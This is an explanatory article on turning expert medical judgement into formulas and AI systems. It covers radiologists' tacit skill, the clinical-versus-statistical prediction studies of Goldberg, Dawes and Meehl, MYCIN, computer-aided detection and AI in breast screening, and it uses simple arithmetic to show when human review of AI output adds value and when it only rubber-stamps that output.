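# Automation of Expert Judgement and Human Oversight of AI Outputs

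## What tacit judgement is, and what a human check on AI has to do

Expert judgement is a trained person's ability to draw a sound conclusion from evidence that no simple rule settles, as when a radiologist decides whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is a tumour. For decades researchers have turned parts of this ability into formulas and computer programs, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce findings, risk scores and draft reports that once needed a specialist. Hospitals and lawmakers commonly require a person to check this output before anyone acts on it. The check sometimes improves the result, but sometimes the person only restates, explains or signs the output, without making a judgement that could have changed it. This is narrating the output, more commonly known as rubber-stamping it. The difference can be hard to see from outside because both kinds of check may end with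 the same signature.

### What radiologists see, explain and bring with them

Much of an expert's skill is tacit knowledge, meaning things the expert can do reliably but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British physician and chemist who became a philosopher. He held that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but can say only vaguely how they recognise it (quoted at length in Jha, *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*). Polanyi argued that this knowledge cannot be fully told even though teachers pass on such recognition through practical exercises, because the exercises work only if the pupil grasps what the demonstration means.

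Polanyi also had a medical example, which Gelwick's *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine* retells from a 1960 address. A psychiatrist showed students a patient having a rare kind of fit, and the students later argued over whether it was epileptic or hysterical. The psychiatrist told them it was a true epileptic seizure, but that he could not tell them how to recognise one and they would have to learn by continued experience.

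Radiology allows a laboratory test of this. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) showed chest X-rays to 16 radiologists, who had each read more than 10,000 X-rays, and 18 final-year medical students. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for any search, and half the images contained a lesion. The students were guessing. The radiologists did significantly better with upright images than with upside-down ones, and when the time rose to 500 milliseconds they improved only on the upright images. Turning an image upside down removes no detail, so the
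 drop in performance suggests that the radiologists were taking in a familiar whole. A second experiment, in which the researchers marked one small patch of tissue in advance and asked whether it was a nodule, supports this interpretation. The radiologists still did better than the students, but orientation no longer mattered.

In several studies that Bilalić and colleagues review, radiologists sensed after a glimpse that a mammogram was abnormal but could not say where the abnormality was. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on images that included earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Some of these mammograms showed no visible sign of cancer, but the radiologists' impressions after a glimpse still gave some indication of it. Training produces this skill. In *Comparable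 prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, people with no radiological experience stayed at chance level even with unlimited time.

A radiologist's first glimpse is unreliable on its own, though, because even a real tacit skill can vary a good deal from one day or one expert to the next. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* tested 39 radiologists, who rated the same images on two occasions after viewing each for half a second. The researchers scored consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.6 is the minimum acceptable. Only 13 radiologists reached 0.6 against their own earlier ratings, and agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

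Experts can describe much of what they do when they read an image in the ordinary way. Yoon, Boutis and colleagues (2020), in *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, had seven medical students and four physicians with radiology training think aloud while reading X-rays of children's elbows. The transcripts showed four processes: forming an overall impression, searching deliberately, applying a rule, and comparing the image with an earlier case. The physicians used the first three more often than the students did. Overall impressions were more common in abnormal cases and deliberate search in normal ones, which makes sense if one odd feature can be enough to call an image abnormal, while calling it normal requires checking all of it. The sample was small, and a think-aloud transcript captures only thoughts that reach attention, so it can record that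 a reader formed an overall impression but not explain how.

Explanations to colleagues have the same gap. Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, asked 13 radiologists and trainees to explain chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. A typical explanation pointed to a region ("this blob"), gave it a technical name such as ground-glass opacity, inferred a disease and proposed a next step, with hedges along the way. Radiologists can put all of these steps into words except the one the others depend on, which is seeing that the blob is the thing to look at. One participant described starting from "areas that seem off".

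Radiologists also use knowledge that is not in the image. Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024), in *Invisible to Machines*, spent 18 months in 2019 and 2020 interviewing and observing radiologists, some of whom used AI tools that detect anomalies in chest X-rays or mammograms. Whether a visible anomaly counted as disease depended on the patient's history, other clinical data and informal norms of the profession, none of which the tools processed. The researchers infer an intrinsic gap between human perception and machine processing, but their fieldwork supports only the narrower claim that these tools lacked this information at the time. A developer can give a model the patient's history, but until someone does, that history is one of the clearest things a human reader can add.

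### Four ways of automating a judgement

Economists long saw tacit skills as a limit on automation, because programmers cannot code rules that nobody can state. Developers have found four ways to deal with this limit, and only some require the expert to explain anything.

The oldest way to automate expert judgement is to ask experts for their rules and write them into a program. Some radiological knowledge suits this well, and Yoon and colleagues give examples for a child's elbow. The pad of fat behind the lower end of the upper arm bone is normally invisible on an X-ray, so a reader who sees it should presume a fracture. To detect a subtle displacement, the reader can draw an imaginary line down the front of the same bone and check where it crosses the bone's end. Early medical "expert systems" chained such rules together. *AI in medical diagnosis* (Göndöcs and Dörfler, 2024) notes that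 these systems succeeded in limited domains and that their reasoning was open to inspection. But a reader needs training to see the fat pad, and the rule does not contain that training.

A developer can instead model the expert's past verdicts without asking for an explanation. Given measurements of each past case and the expert's verdict on it, a statistical procedure finds the formula that best predicts the verdicts from the measurements. Psychologists did this with simple linear formulas for radiologists judging stomach ulcers. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* found that measurements of the whole mammogram predicted even radiologists' half-second impressions of how abnormal the image was. Because such a model is fitted to the expert's opinions, it will reproduce any mistake that the expert makes consistently.

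A program that learns from labelled examples is trained to match the right answer, as far as anyone knows it, rather than the expert's opinion. Developers collect images and label each one, ideally using a biopsy or what later happened to the patient. The program computes a probability for an image, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this across many images. CheXpert, a system for chest X-rays that Kaufman and Kirsh discuss, produces output such as "pulmonary edema, p = 0.824". It responds to differences in shading whether or not any word exists for them, and the coloured heat map that commonly accompanies such a result marks the influential pixels without giving a reason. Polanyi remarked that discovering the shape of an egg from a list of the coordinates of points on its surface would take years of labour. An image classifier receives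 an X-ray in roughly that form, as a grid of brightness values, and finds the shape by calculation. The knowledge has still not been put into words, but the task is now measurable and repeatable. The finished model gives the same image the same score every time, and anyone with fresh labelled images can count its errors. That count is only as good as the labels, and where the labels are radiologists' opinions, the method moves back towards modelling the expert.

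Free text, such as a chatbot's answer to a patient, has no single correct label, so developers assess it with scoring guides, or rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as an explicit set of criteria that turns a complex judgement of quality into a usable standard. A person or a second model marks each criterion, and the marks are used to grade a language model or as the reward signal that trains it. Writing the criteria is slow expert work. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 clinicians divided the work of writing criteria, auditing the evidence and settling disputes. They matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so that "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" earned credit in different circumstances. In a pilot, *ClinConsensus* (2026) found that most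 cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, because shorter lists missed core content and longer ones spread the score over minor details. In *RubricsTree* (2026), splitting the criteria into yes-or-no items raised an automated grader's agreement with six medical experts from 0.291 to 0.876 on a scale with a maximum of 1. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes from earlier research on assessment that vague criteria lead raters to read them differently or to fall back on a general impression. Rubrics therefore meet Polanyi's difficulty again, because someone has to put the expert's judgement into words. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, try to get around this by inferring the criteria from comments that experts have left in the margins of drafts.

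### What oversight consists of

Göndöcs and Dörfler concluded from interviews with 17 dermatologists that diagnosing melanoma involves a prediction of how likely cancer is and a judgement about what to do with that prediction. A doctor working alone does both together, but when an AI supplies the prediction, the doctor has to decide how far to trust it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when there is a risk to reduce. It defines the effectiveness of oversight as the resulting fall in the likelihood and severity of harm. Laws have their own definitions, but this one is useful for comparing cases because it measures effectiveness by results. A hospital that appoints and trains an overseer and records every signature still has no effective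 oversight if patients are harmed as often and as severely as before.

The framework distinguishes three levels of ambition. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because there may be no sign that anything is wrong, and the person has to notice the bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy is the most demanding level, because the person must correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately.

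Oversight also does not always happen one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. People doing systemic oversight watch results over many patients and retrain, redesign or restrict the tool when its performance drifts. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital whose radiologists rarely catch an error in real time might still have good systemic oversight if someone collects the errors and acts on them.

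Monitoring can fail because evidence of a mistake never reaches the reviewer, or because the reviewer overlooks or misreads it. Intervening also takes authority, skill and time, and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output leave less time for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm with no real means of doing so.

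They also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, like finding a lesion in an X-ray. Two standard measures for such tasks are sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom a test or reader correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test or reader correctly clears. Suppose 10 women in a group of 1,000 have breast cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It will flag 9 of the 10 women with cancer and about 50 of the 990 without, so most of the women it flags do not have cancer. Its accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is about 95%, lower than the 99% accuracy of a test that clears everyone and finds no cancer.

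People who check machines are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, despite contrary evidence. A radiologist may accept the software's mark on healthy tissue, or overlook a visible tumour because the software didn't mark it. The second error is probably harder to guard against, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

### Counting what a reviewer adds

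A little arithmetic shows when a check improves results. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let the catch rate, *c*, be the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the spoil rate, *s*, the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. After review, two groups of cases are right. One consists of outputs that were right and that the reviewer left alone, a share *a*(1 − *s*) of the total. The other consists of outputs that were wrong and that the reviewer corrected, a share (1 − *a*)*c*. So

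accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting the original accuracy *a* leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*, meaning that the errors caught outnumber the right answers spoiled. Here are the figures for a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers.

| AI accuracy before review | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy after review |
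|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 80 | 16 | 0.864 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 20 | 19 | 0.951 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 0.974 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. The check clearly helps with the weakest system, but at 0.95 it gains only one case in a thousand, and at 0.99 it lowers accuracy because there are few errors left to catch and many right answers to spoil. The break-even point is *a* = *c*/(*c* + *s*), which for this reviewer is about 0.952. Better detection alone would not make the check useful in the last row, since a reviewer who caught every error but still spoiled 2% of right answers would lower the system's accuracy from 99% to about 98%. To improve that system's accuracy with a catch rate of 40%, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 1 right answer in 250.

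In practice *c* and *s* vary even for the same person, depending on how hard the cases are, what the screen shows and how much time there is. They may also change with *a*, because a more accurate system goes longer between errors, and people are bad at staying vigilant through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Rates measured under one set of conditions may therefore not hold under others. The formula also compares the reviewed result only with the AI alone. Synergy requires beating the unaided human too, whose performance has to be measured separately.

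For a person who narrates, both *c* and *s* are near zero, so accuracy after review is close to *a*. The results are no worse than the machine's own, which may be very good, but the check has not improved them. Automation bias pushes reviewers toward narrating.

How often a reviewer agrees with the AI is not enough to identify a narrator. Suppose an AI is right in 990 cases out of 1,000. One reviewer corrects nine of the ten errors and spoils one right answer. Another corrects none and spoils ten. Both agree with the AI 99% of the time, but the first raises accuracy to 99.8% and the second lowers it to 98%. A narrator, who agrees 100% of the time, would look much like either of them in the hospital's records, and high agreement is not suspicious in itself because two competent readers of the same clear image should agree. Telling the three reviewers apart requires checking their decisions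 against the cases where the AI was wrong. Finding those cases takes evidence beyond the AI's answer and the reviewer's response to it: a biopsy or later diagnosis, errors that an experimenter planted on purpose, or the reader's own answer, recorded before the AI's appeared. Where the records include outcomes, a statistical test can also show whether the doctors' decisions contain information that the AI's score lacks.

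Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, though some harm patients more than others. Missing a haemorrhage can kill someone, while a false alarm may lead to a second scan and an anxious afternoon. Suppose that the four errors caught in the table's last row were all missed haemorrhages, and that the 20 or so spoiled answers were all healthy scans sent on for another look. Accuracy has fallen, but patients as a group are better off if missing a haemorrhage does more than about five times the harm of a false alarm. Review is then useful when (1 − *a*)*cV* > *asW*, where *V* is the average harm that a catch prevents and *W* is the average harm that a spoiled answer causes. Conversely, a reviewer who mostly removes harmless false alarms but occasionally rejects a true finding may raise accuracy and still leave patients worse off.

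## Stomach ulcers on X-ray: a radiologist's judgement written as a formula

In the 1960s, doctors often investigated a stomach ulcer by having the patient swallow barium, which outlines the stomach wall on an X-ray. The radiologist then had to judge from the image whether the ulcer was cancerous. According to Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, a benign ulcer tends to have a smooth, deep crater that bulges beyond the stomach's normal outline, with smooth folds of lining that reach the crater's edge. A malignant ulcer tends to have a shallow, irregular crater inside the outline, with lumpy folds that stop short of the crater. These are only tendencies, so the radiologist has to weigh the signs against one another.

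Radiologists did not always explain their judgements well. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) retells a story about a radiologist famous for diagnostic skill. Asked why a shadow was a metastatic lesion (a cancer that had spread from elsewhere), the radiologist replied, "Because it looks like it!" Paul Slovic and two fellow psychologists, Paul Hoffman and Leonard Rorer, set out to describe such judgements with a formula.

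### Nine radiologists and 96 invented ulcers

In the 1968 study, nine radiologists read descriptions of ulcers, without seeing X-rays, and used seven signs to judge how likely each ulcer was to be malignant. Slovic explains that the method needs cases that combine the signs systematically, so that a researcher can separate the influence of each one. According to Michael Lewis's book *The Undoing Project*, quoted in Evslin's *Don't Believe the Experts* (2017), the doctors rated 96 different ulcers twice each, in shuffled order, on a seven-point scale from "definitely malignant" to "definitely benign".

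A simple weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in the ratings. The radiologists sometimes read one sign differently depending on another (an interaction, in statistical terms), but Slovic reports that this had only a slight influence overall. Slovic ran the same analysis on two stockbrokers, who rated 128 invented companies on 11 factors. Taken separately, the factors accounted for about 72% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 80% in the other's, and interactions added 7% and 5%. Slovic describes the radiologists' percentages as comparable.

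The radiologists disagreed with one another, and the formulas allowed the researchers to trace these disagreements to differences in how each doctor used the signs. According to Lewis, each radiologist also gave at least one ulcer two different ratings.

Evslin adds that a simple algorithm built from the doctors' own explanations did better than the best doctor in the group. The ratings cannot show this, because the ulcers were invented and had no biopsy results to check against. Measuring accuracy requires real X-rays. In *The accuracy of radiological diagnosis* (1975), two radiologists read X-rays of 145 ulcers that surgeons had removed, so a tissue examination could settle each case. They correctly identified 99.5% of the benign ulcers but only 68.6% of the malignant ones.

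### Fitting a formula to a judge

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist rates ulcers from 1 (definitely benign) to 7 (definitely malignant) using only two signs, an irregular crater and folds that stop short. Each sign is either present or absent, so there are four possible combinations, and the radiologist rates each twice.

| Invented ulcer | First rating | Second rating | Formula |
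|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Short folds only | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Irregular crater only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both signs | 7 | 5 | 6 |

To fit a linear model, code each sign as 1 if present and 0 if absent, then find the weights that make the squared differences between the formula and the ratings as small as possible. In a balanced set like this one, the weight of a sign is just the average rating with it minus the average rating without it. Ulcers with an irregular crater average 5.5 and the others 2.5, so the crater's weight is 3. The same subtraction for the folds gives 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. An ulcer with neither sign starts at 2, and the whole formula is

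rating = 2 + 3 × (irregular crater) + 1 × (short folds).

The formula copies the radiologist's judgement without any information about which ulcers were cancers, yet it may be more accurate than the radiologist. In the second round, the radiologist gave a 3 to the ulcer with no suspicious signs and a 2 to the ulcer with short folds, reversing their usual order. Fatigue or distraction could cause this. The formula applies the radiologist's average weights every time, so it always puts these two ulcers in the same order. If the signs do indicate cancer and the radiologist's inconsistencies are unrelated to the disease, the formula's scores will match the true diagnoses more closely than the radiologist's ratings did.

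A formula that predicts a judge's ratings well may still be a poor description of how the judge thinks. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, introduced the word "paramorphic" for a model that reproduces judgements without necessarily following the same mental steps. The distinction matters especially for interactions. If the radiologist in the example added an extra point whenever both signs appeared together, the four average ratings would be 2, 3, 5 and 7. The best weighted sum would be within a quarter of a point of each average, and the interaction would account for less than 2% of the variance in those averages, even though the radiologist really was reading the signs as a pattern. Slovic had the same worry. Measured by how far they moved the brokers' average ratings, interactions made up 27% of all effects for one broker and 19% for the other.

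### Goldberg's test against real diagnoses

A formula that copies an expert's judgement removes the expert's inconsistency but may also lose some valid pattern-reading, and whether it outperforms the expert depends on how much it loses. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis against which judgements could be checked. Every patient had completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated each profile from least to most psychotic. Clinicians at the time believed that the pattern of scores was what mattered, so a weighted sum of the scores should have done badly.

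Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings and compared both with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses (1 would be perfect and 0 useless), and the typical formula reached 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than their own formulas. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

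An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows where the difference comes from:

judge's accuracy = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All the terms are correlations. *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's answers. *G* is the agreement between those two sums. *C* measures whether the judge's departures from the formula tend to be right, as they would be if the judge were picking up real patterns. The formula's accuracy is *G* *R*ₑ. Goldberg's psychologists averaged *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. They were right that they could see patterns, but this raised their accuracy by a little under 0.05, while inconsistency in following their own formulas lowered it by about 0.07.

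The advantage was small, and in two of the seven groups of patients the typical psychologist did slightly or clearly better than the formula. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did better than either, with a correlation of 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average did no better (0.33). This fits the explanation, since averaging many people's ratings already cancels most of their individual inconsistency. Averaging takes a lot of work, though, because every psychologist has to judge every case.

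### Equal weights

Nine years later Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether there was anything special about the expert's weights. He and Bernard Corrigan had taken five sets of data and replaced the weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each variable (higher test scores, say, always count in an applicant's favour). They tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, then put all the variables on a common scale and weighted them equally. The figures are correlations with the true outcome. The last column shows weights fitted to the outcomes and tested on fresh cases.

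| What people predicted | Average judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
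| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights beat the judges' formulas every time. The last row is the most surprising because the experimenters had calculated the ellipses' values by multiplying features, yet simply adding them still came very close. Sums with different weights tend to rank cases in much the same order. In Dawes's example, doubling one of two unrelated variables before adding them gives totals that correlate at 0.80 with the totals from doubling the other.

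If almost any weights will do, the formula in Goldberg's study succeeds because the expert knows which facts to look at and which way each should shift the judgement, not because it captures a finely tuned weighting of those facts. Dawes argues that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it.

In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored individual features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived. A statistical formula that combined the same doctors' feature scores did predict survival, so the scores contained useful information that the overall ratings failed to capture.

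Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the formulas fitted to their judgements were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, most of the formulas were more accurate than the officers. A formula's accuracy therefore also depends on someone preparing its inputs sensibly.

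### The clinicians' replies

These studies were part of an argument that the psychologist Paul Meehl had begun in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons and found that statistical methods generally did at least as well as clinicians. Twenty-five years later, Dawes could find no study in which clinicians did better than statistical methods when both used the same codable information. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the example of parole decisions in Pennsylvania.

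Meehl supplied one of the clinicians' best replies. A formula may correctly predict that someone goes to the cinema most Fridays, but anyone who knows the person broke a leg this morning should ignore that prediction. In the ulcer example, the equivalent might be a biopsy result already in the patient's notes. Such facts are too rare to be given a weight in a formula, but a person can recognise their importance at once.

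However, people may see broken legs in too many cases. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula of Goldberg's for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician had been shown to do better. The staff could see the errors they would have caught, but couldn't see as clearly the right answers they would have spoiled.

Another reply was that the cases were artificial. This is a fair criticism of the ulcer study, where the descriptions had already reduced an unclear image to a simple list. It applies less to Goldberg, who used real patients, though a clinician would not normally diagnose psychosis from a questionnaire without meeting the person. CogSci Summaries, a site that condenses cognitive science papers, gives the statistical side's reason for such restrictions, which is that a fair comparison requires both methods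 to use the same data. This is the right way to find out who combines facts better, but it doesn't show whether a hospital's doctors know additional facts.

In practice, doctors often have information that the formula lacks, such as the patient histories and other clinical context that Anichini and colleagues saw radiologists use. The studies therefore suggest only that a doctor who checks a formula's score using nothing but the signs that went into it will probably make the result worse. To improve it, the doctor needs either new information or a reason to think that someone recorded a sign wrongly. Researchers can use hospital records to test whether doctors have useful information that a score lacks, as a later study of emergency-room bleeding did.

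Another complaint was that correlation ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes answered that most such decisions mean choosing the best from a group, and a good ranking is enough for that. This works for admitting students, but ulcer patients don't compete for a diagnosis, and somebody still has to decide how high a score should lead to surgery.

### MYCIN and the trouble with asking experts

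While psychologists were fitting formulas to experts' answers, computer scientists were trying to write down the experts' reasons. The best-known medical result was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules. One was roughly this: if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

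The program worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that could establish it and asking the doctor for any facts it lacked. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second closed part of the remaining gap to certainty. If another rule had pointed to *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.5, the total would have been 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. A doctor who doubted the advice could ask for the rules behind it and might find one that didn't apply to the patient, whereas a weighted sum is harder to challenge in this way.

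To get the rules out of the experts, developers interviewed them, ran the program on cases, showed them its mistakes and asked what rule was missing. This was slow, and people in the field came to call it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts' accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable. One of Slovic's stockbrokers had personally chosen the 11 factors and gave an elaborate rationale for each, yet only six had a significant effect of their own on that broker's ratings. Slovic later asked both brokers to divide 100 points among the factors by importance. The first broker's answers closely matched one measure of the factors' actual influence, while the other broker had less insight, a difference that a developer could not have learned from interviews alone.

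### Someone still had to see the signs

*The Logic of Clinical Judgment* sets out an argument, like Polanyi's, that a doctor's intuitive judgement may be as hard to reduce to rules as the recognition of a face. For the ulcers, the argument was wrong about weighing the signs, which turned out to be the easy part to automate, but right about seeing them. Before either kind of program could run, a person had to look at a crater and decide that it was irregular, or look down a microscope and decide that a bacterium was rod-shaped. Doctors examining the same ulcer can disagree about such features, and a formula processes a mistaken description in the same way as a correct one.

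Some later researchers divided the work in the same way. *Enhancing and Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy* describes two aids for reading mammograms, a checklist on which the radiologist scores each feature and a computer program that merges the scores into a probability of cancer. When D'Orsi, Getty and Swets (1992) tested this approach with six radiologists, sensitivity rose by about 5 percentage points at a fixed specificity of 85%, and by about 15 points on the harder cases. The radiologists always read without the aids first, so practice may explain some of the gain. They also still had to find and score each feature themselves. Computers took over that job only when developers began training them on labelled images.

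## Breast screening: from marking suspicious spots to reporting without a radiologist

Before developers trained networks on labelled images, some software could already search a mammogram for suspicious spots, but the radiologist still made the judgement. In September 2026 a company gained European certification for software that can issue some women's screening results without a radiologist looking at the images.

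A screening programme invites healthy women for mammograms at regular intervals. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each woman's images independently (double reading). In the German programme, if either reader suspects cancer, at least three radiologists confer on whether to recall the woman for further tests. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time looking at healthy breasts.

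### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) came into clinical use in the late 1990s. The software searched for patterns that often accompany cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits and dense patches of tissue, and marked each spot for the radiologist to check. It did not rate how suspicious each spot was. Jonas Muff, chief executive of Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, writes that these tools had a recurring problem with false positives.

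In an early test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that screening had passed as normal. Of these, 31 came from women who later had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. The software marked the right place in 16 of the 31. It also marked something in 73 of the 89 women without cancer, and averaged 2.8 marks per case. With the marks, the radiologists found the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings instead of 17%.

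Over the whole test, that came to 58 more cancers found and 118 more false recalls. That balance depends on how many of the women have cancer, and in the test a quarter did. If instead 2 women in every 1,000 had a cancer that radiologists would probably miss, and the radiologists changed their behaviour in the same way, then for every 5,000 women they would find about one more cancer and recall about 350 more healthy women.

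*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* describes an American study of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009 that found no benefit from CAD in practice. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, describes some studies that found higher detection rates with CAD and others that found no difference, and notes that recalls rose when a single reader used CAD. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected CAD to become an increasingly important tool, provided that designers dealt with some neglected problems.

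The results were probably disappointing partly because so few of the marks were right. At 2.8 marks per woman, the software makes 2,800 marks for every 1,000 women. If five of the women have cancer and the software marks each cancer in both views of the breast, 10 marks are right and 2,790 are wrong. A radiologist who dismissed every mark would be right about more than 99% of them but would gain nothing from the software.

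### Labels, scores and reading rules

Modern systems use deep learning, in which a network with many layers learns from labelled examples. The usual kind for images, a convolutional network, passes small grids of numbers over the picture. Each grid responds to a particular local arrangement of light and dark, and later layers combine the responses into larger patterns and finally a score.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company Vara trained and validated its models on more than 2 million images labelled normal, benign or malignant. The labels came from radiologists' reports and annotations and from biopsies, and Vara confirmed the normal ones with the results of later screenings. Radiologists also drew outlines on more than 200,000 images to show the network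 where the findings were.

The later screenings matter because doctors take biopsies only where somebody has seen something suspicious. A cancer that every reader overlooked would not be biopsied, and would enter the training data as a normal image unless someone checked the woman's later health. The same problem affects tests of finished systems. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* reviewed six studies that reported error rates, and two of them counted only cancers found at screening. By that standard, a cancer missed by both the radiologists and the software would not count as an error, and if the software spotted a cancer the radiologists had missed, that would count as a false positive.

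The length of follow-up also affects the results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. Sensitivity was 43.7% for the first radiologist and 54.1% for the AI. Some of the cancers diagnosed three years later may have been invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram, so these percentages are not comparable with those from a study that stopped after one or two years.

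Vara's models give each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), taking earlier mammograms into account where they exist. The company then sets cut-offs using past examinations that are representative of German screening. Its targets are to tag 60% of examinations as normal and raise an alert for 1.5%. Suppose, with invented cut-offs, that 60% of past examinations scored below 0.1 on one model and 1.5% scored above 0.9 on another. The software could tag everything below 0.1 as normal, raise an alert for everything above 0.9 and leave the rest unmarked. Vara chooses the target percentages, and moving a cut-off changes the number of missed cancers and false alarms without any change to the network.

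Programmes can use the same AI score to replace one of two readers, to decide how many radiologists read an examination, or to clear examinations without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of the first option, in which one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone found 0.98 times as many as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04). The radiologist therefore added few cancers to the AI's total, though a reader can also help by removing false alarms.

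### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden that used AI to determine how many radiologists read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

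*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, the average examination needed about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings instead of 2, a 45% reduction. The trial reported 44%.

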